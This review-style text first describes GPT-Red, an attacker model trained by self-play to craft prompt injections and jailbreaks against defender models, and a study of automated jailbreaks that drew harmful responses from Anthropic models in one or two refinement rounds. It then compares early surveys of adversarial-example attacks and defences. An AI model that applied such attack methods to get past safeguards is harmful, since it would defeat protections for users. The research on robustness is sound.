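*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a form of self-play to train a separate model as an attacker. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. The attacker can test drafts on a defender before submitting its final version. OpenAI used many defenders because training against only one often left the attacker with one narrow style of attack. Xhonneux and colleagues had reduced the computation needed for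 each attack, whereas OpenAI used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model to train an attacker that it could reuse.

Earlier versions of this attacker have supplied training data for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in scenarios not used in training, but GPT-Red had helped to train the model, so a different attacker might do better. On other attacks and tasks kept out of training, the model's average rate of resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues also replayed a set of human-written injections. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but the people who wrote them had been attacking older models and could not adapt.

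Defences against jailbreaks remain weaker. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved". *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried automated jailbreaks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Most attempts failed, but a panel of judge models confirmed 1,315 harmful responses from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacker usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement.

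## The surveys of attacks and defences

The best-known surveys of adversarial examples appeared between 2017 and 2019, so they predate the methods for training chat models against jailbreaks. Even then, the literature was growing too fast for a survey to keep up. In late 2017, Biggio and Roli reported that more than 150 papers on the subject had been posted on arXiv in the previous two years. Because of this pace, Yuan and colleagues covered nothing published after October 2017.

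### What each survey covers

Yuan and colleagues survey attacks on deep networks at test time. Besides image classification, they cover tasks such as segmentation, where an attack can erase pedestrians from a network's map of a street, and reading comprehension, where adding a distracting sentence to a paragraph fooled all sixteen models in one test. Biggio and Roli start earlier and cover a wider range of systems, from spam filters to robots, as well as the poisoning of training data.

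*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, by Naveed Akhtar and Ajmal Mian, covers only computer vision. It has a separate section on physical attacks, written in reply to researchers who thought adversarial examples mattered little in practice. One example is a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled as a rifle from a range of angles.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) also covers attacks that copy a model or reveal its training data. *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) covers only object recognition and discusses causes, security and transfer at greater length. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, by Han Xu and colleagues, also covers networks that classify the nodes of a graph. An attacker can mislead these networks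 by changing a couple of links.

### One attack in four taxonomies

FGSM is about the simplest attack there is, yet four of these surveys classify it differently.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Akhtar and Mian | Chakraborty and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Aim | Untargeted | Targeted | Untargeted, with a targeted variant | Either |
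| Number of steps | One | One | One, with an iterative variant | One |
| Limit on the change | None | L-infinity | A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the size | L-infinity |

Xu and colleagues correctly state that the original method is untargeted, that the variant stepping towards a chosen label is targeted, and that neither changes any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$.

FGSM's step has size $\varepsilon$ by construction, so its formula needs no separate constraint, which may be why Yuan and colleagues entered "none". But they also entered "none" for the basic iterative method, which clips the image back into the budget after every step.

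Akhtar and Mian define a targeted attack as one that aims for a specific label, but their table lists FGSM, which doesn't, as targeted. The table also lists L-BFGS as a one-shot attack with an L-infinity limit, although their formula for it uses the L2 norm and the method runs a long search. It puts the least-likely-label attack in the same row as the basic iterative method and labels both untargeted, although the least-likely-label attack aims for a specific label.

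Chakraborty and colleagues divide an attack into two stages, where the attacker first finds the directions in which the network is most sensitive and then chooses a change. They place FGSM in the first stage, although its formula does both at once, and present it as an efficient way to find the smallest change that causes an error. However, FGSM doesn't look for the smallest change, since it uses the whole of $\varepsilon$ even when half would have been enough.

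#### The same words with different meanings

Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" if it aims to get particular people's inputs misclassified, and "error-specific" if it aims for a particular wrong label. An attack that makes a door camera mistake one particular employee for anybody else is targeted in their sense but untargeted in the sense the other surveys use. They knew about the conflict and kept their wording because security researchers had used it first.

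The surveys also disagree about how much a black-box attacker may know. If an attacker knows the network's design and can collect similar training images but has never seen the weights, Akhtar and Mian would call the attack black-box, while Biggio and Roli, like NIST, call it grey-box. Chakraborty and colleagues divide black-box attackers into three kinds, according to whether the attacker has the training distribution, can send chosen queries, or can only watch other people's inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, for an attacker who uses full access to the target to train a generator of adversarial examples and afterwards no longer needs the target.

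Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge of the target. Someone attacking an image classifier through queries at least knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kinds of pictures it was trained on. Someone attacking a malware detector has to find out whether it inspects a program's code or its behaviour, because inserting code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only watches behaviour.

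The surveys also define "reactive" and "proactive" defences differently. For Biggio and Roli, a reactive defence responds to attacks that have already happened, for instance by retraining on recent spam, and a proactive one anticipates attacks. Yuan and colleagues call a defence reactive if it works on a finished network and proactive if it changes how the network is trained. A filter that rejects suspicious images is therefore proactive under the first definition and reactive under the second.

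### Where the surveys disagree

#### The starting date

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, and Serban and colleagues follow them. Akhtar and Mian begin with Szegedy and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues cover earlier work briefly, in a section on spam filters, and start their main account in 2014. That is the year Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference, though they had posted it in December 2013. Biggio and Roli's timeline also uses formal publication dates, so it puts the two gradient attacks of 2013 in different years.

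A survey that starts its history with Szegedy and colleagues tends to adopt their definition of the problem, in which the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the total change must be as small as possible so that people don't notice it, and Yuan and colleagues call small perturbations "a fundamental premise". Yet Yuan and colleagues also include images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that a network labels with over 99% confidence. Those images have no original, so there is no perturbation to measure.

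#### Smallest change or most confident error

Serban and colleagues think that insisting on small changes has misled people about security. A spammer can rewrite an entire email, and a classifier can't tell a small change from a large one, so the two are equivalent for security purposes.

Biggio and Roli recommend that researchers draw a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the change the attacker may make. Measuring accuracy at only one size can mislead, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may be less accurate than others when the attacker can make larger changes.

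They illustrate this with the vision system of a humanoid robot called iCub, which recognises 28 household objects. A deep network turned each picture into features, which an SVM classified. One version also rejected any picture whose features lay far from the training examples. This defence helped against small changes but caused some extra mistakes on unaltered pictures. It stopped working as the allowed changes grew, because the attack could then give a picture of a laundry detergent bottle the features of a cup while it still looked like detergent. Someone who had tested only small changes would have thought the defence worked.

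Biggio and Roli add that minimal perturbations can only give guarantees about an average level of change. That is true if a researcher reports only the average, but the individual distances hold more information than that. Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel $x$, which is Xu and colleagues' definition of robustness, with $r(x)=0$ if the classifier is already wrong. The curve is then

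$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(x) > \varepsilon\big),$$

and the area underneath it is the average smallest distance:

$$\int_0^\infty P\big(r(x) > \varepsilon\big)\, d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[r(x)].$$

Suppose the smallest distances for four images are 2, 2, 2 and 2 with one classifier and 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 4 with another. Both average 2. At a budget of 1, the first classifier gets all four images right and the second gets two. At a budget of 2.5, the first gets none right and the second still gets two. The average doesn't show this difference, but a list of the four distances gives the accuracy at every budget.

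The two ways of testing would agree if the attacks found the true optimum, but in practice they don't. High-confidence attacks have an advantage because examples that only just cross the boundary transfer poorly. Biggio and Roli point out that high-confidence examples broke several defences designed around minimal ones.

#### Whether the basic iterative method and PGD are one attack

Akhtar and Mian treat the basic iterative method as equivalent to the L-infinity version of PGD, and credit Mądry and colleagues with the observation. Biggio and Roli see both attacks as rediscoveries of the projected-gradient attacks that their group and others had already used. Serban and colleagues, who call PGD the "first order adversary", complain that Akhtar and Mian leave it out, along with all defences with proofs. Akhtar and Mian's current text mentions PGD and describes two provable defences, so Serban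 and colleagues may have read an earlier draft.

The basic iterative method and PGD use the same update rule, but PGD starts from a random point. This matters when testing a defence because the random start can carry the attack past misleading gradients near the clean image. It also makes restarts useful, since an attack that always starts from the clean image gives the same result every time. A defence that has withstood the basic iterative method therefore still needs to be tested with PGD.

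#### Accuracy and robustness

Akhtar and Mian report a comparison of eight ImageNet networks in which the more accurate ones were generally also harder to fool. Yuan and colleagues mention a "no free lunch" result, in which accuracy and robustness trade off. Both results can hold because the eight networks differed in design and none had been trained to resist attacks, while the trade-off appears when someone trains a single design for robustness. The eight-network comparison also relied on FGSM and related methods, which are weak attacks on ImageNet.

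### How well the verdicts have lasted

All the surveys warn that defences tend to work against some attacks and fail against others. This general warning has held up better than their remarks on particular defences. The last column of the table below gives accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, except in the last row, where it gives the lowest figures in the record of attacks on Mądry's released networks.

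| Defence | What a survey reported | Accuracy under later or stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Can detect FGSM, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack (Yuan and colleagues) | 9% on CIFAR-10 |
| Random resizing and padding | Makes adversarial examples less effective (Akhtar and Mian) | 0% on ImageNet |
| Defense-GAN | "Quite effective" if its generator is well trained (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 55% on MNIST |
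| PGD training | 89% on MNIST and 45% on CIFAR-10 (Akhtar and Mian) | 88% and 44% |

Only the defence in the last row held up. Akhtar and Mian noticed that Mądry's were the only defences anyone had tested extensively, but they listed the method under "miscellaneous approaches" rather than in their section on adversarial training.

The other surveys of the time gave a worse account of adversarial training. Yuan and colleagues' section on it omits the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which appeared five months before the survey's cut-off. Yuan and colleagues relied on the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, and so wrote that adversarial training helps against one-step attacks but not iterative ones, and is best kept for preventing overfitting. Chakraborty and colleagues cite neither Mądry's paper nor the tests by Athalye and colleagues. They write that a random step followed by an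 ordinary attack easily gets around adversarial training, which was true of the one-step kind that Tramèr and colleagues had tested.

Chakraborty and colleagues named NULL labelling the most effective defence to date. It gives the classifier an extra label, NULL, and trains it to put more probability on that label the more an image has been altered. Its designers meant it to stop transferred examples, not an attacker with access to the weights. The defeat of a similar defence had already given reason for doubt. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier detector with an extra class for adversarial images, and report that Carlini and Wagner defeated it and several others after slightly changing their attack's loss function.

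Chakraborty and colleagues also cited a comparison in which JPEG compression beat the other image-processing defences under every type of attack. Akhtar and Mian had already reported adversarial examples that survive JPEG compression. They also noted that strong compression harms accuracy on clean images, while weak compression leaves too much of the perturbation in place.

In 2019, Xu and colleagues sorted defences into gradient masking, robust optimisation (which includes adversarial training) and detection. This is a sensible way to sort what people had tried, but it doesn't show which defences work. Gradient masking is included because many people proposed it, and by then it had become the standard example of a defence that only looks strong.

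#### Mistakes that a reader could copy

Yuan and colleagues say that defensive distillation reduced the saliency map attack's success rate "by 0.5% and 5%" on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those are roughly the success rates that remained, so they make a large reduction look negligible. They also describe $Z$ in Carlini and Wagner's loss as the softmax function, but it stands for the raw scores before the softmax. An attack coded from their description would lack the feature that let the original beat distillation.

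Other errors appear in more than one survey. Xu and colleagues, like Biggio and Roli, overstate the 2013 digit experiment. They describe it as an attack on small neural networks as well as SVMs. Formulas and headline numbers are worth checking in the original papers.

### What the surveys leave out about cost

Yuan and colleagues record computation only by classifying attacks as one-time or iterative. They advise that an attacker who must work in real time may have to use a one-time attack. But their iterative category ranges from the basic iterative method, which takes 20 passes at a budget of 16 levels, to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which takes up to 200,000 passes.

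Akhtar and Mian rate each attack's strength with asterisks, which they say reflect their impression of the literature. L-BFGS and FGSM get the same rating. Neither survey's summary table has a column for passes, queries or time, so the tables don't show which attack is most effective for a given amount of computation.

Such a comparison would have been hard to make from published results. Yuan and colleagues complained that most papers came without code, and often without their settings, and that researchers reached different conclusions because their experiments differed. They proposed a common platform where attackers and defenders would use the same data, threat model and classifiers, and people would check that the altered images were still recognisable. Three years later RobustBench provided much of this for defences, but without the human check.

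Earlier researchers had modelled training as a game between classifier and attacker, and Biggio and Roli thought that generating enough attacks to play it might take too much computation with large datasets. For linear SVMs, as for logistic regression, the worst loss within a perturbation budget has an exact formula, so the defender can minimise it directly without running an attack. Biggio and Roli cite a more general result, that training a linear SVM against bounded worst-case noise amounts to adding a penalty on its weights, with an L1 penalty for L-infinity noise and an L2 penalty for L2 noise. Penalties that people had used for years to prevent overfitting were therefore already defences against particular attackers. Deep networks have no such exact formula, so their defenders have to generate attacks during training.

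### Which survey to read

Biggio and Roli's survey is the best starting point for readers from computer security. Its account of attackers' goals, knowledge and capability has dated least because it depends little on particular attacks. Yuan and colleagues' survey is the most convenient source for the formulas of attacks up to 2017, though they need checking against the original papers. Akhtar and Mian's survey is better on physical attacks and on the competing explanations of why adversarial examples exist.

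Xu and colleagues give the clearest definitions, and their survey is the best choice for graph data. Serban and colleagues explain the machine-learning background at greater length. Chakraborty and colleagues' survey is useful for attacks on privacy and on training data, but its advice on defences was out of date when it appeared. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a safer guide to terminology than any of these surveys, and RobustBench is a better source on which image defences work now.
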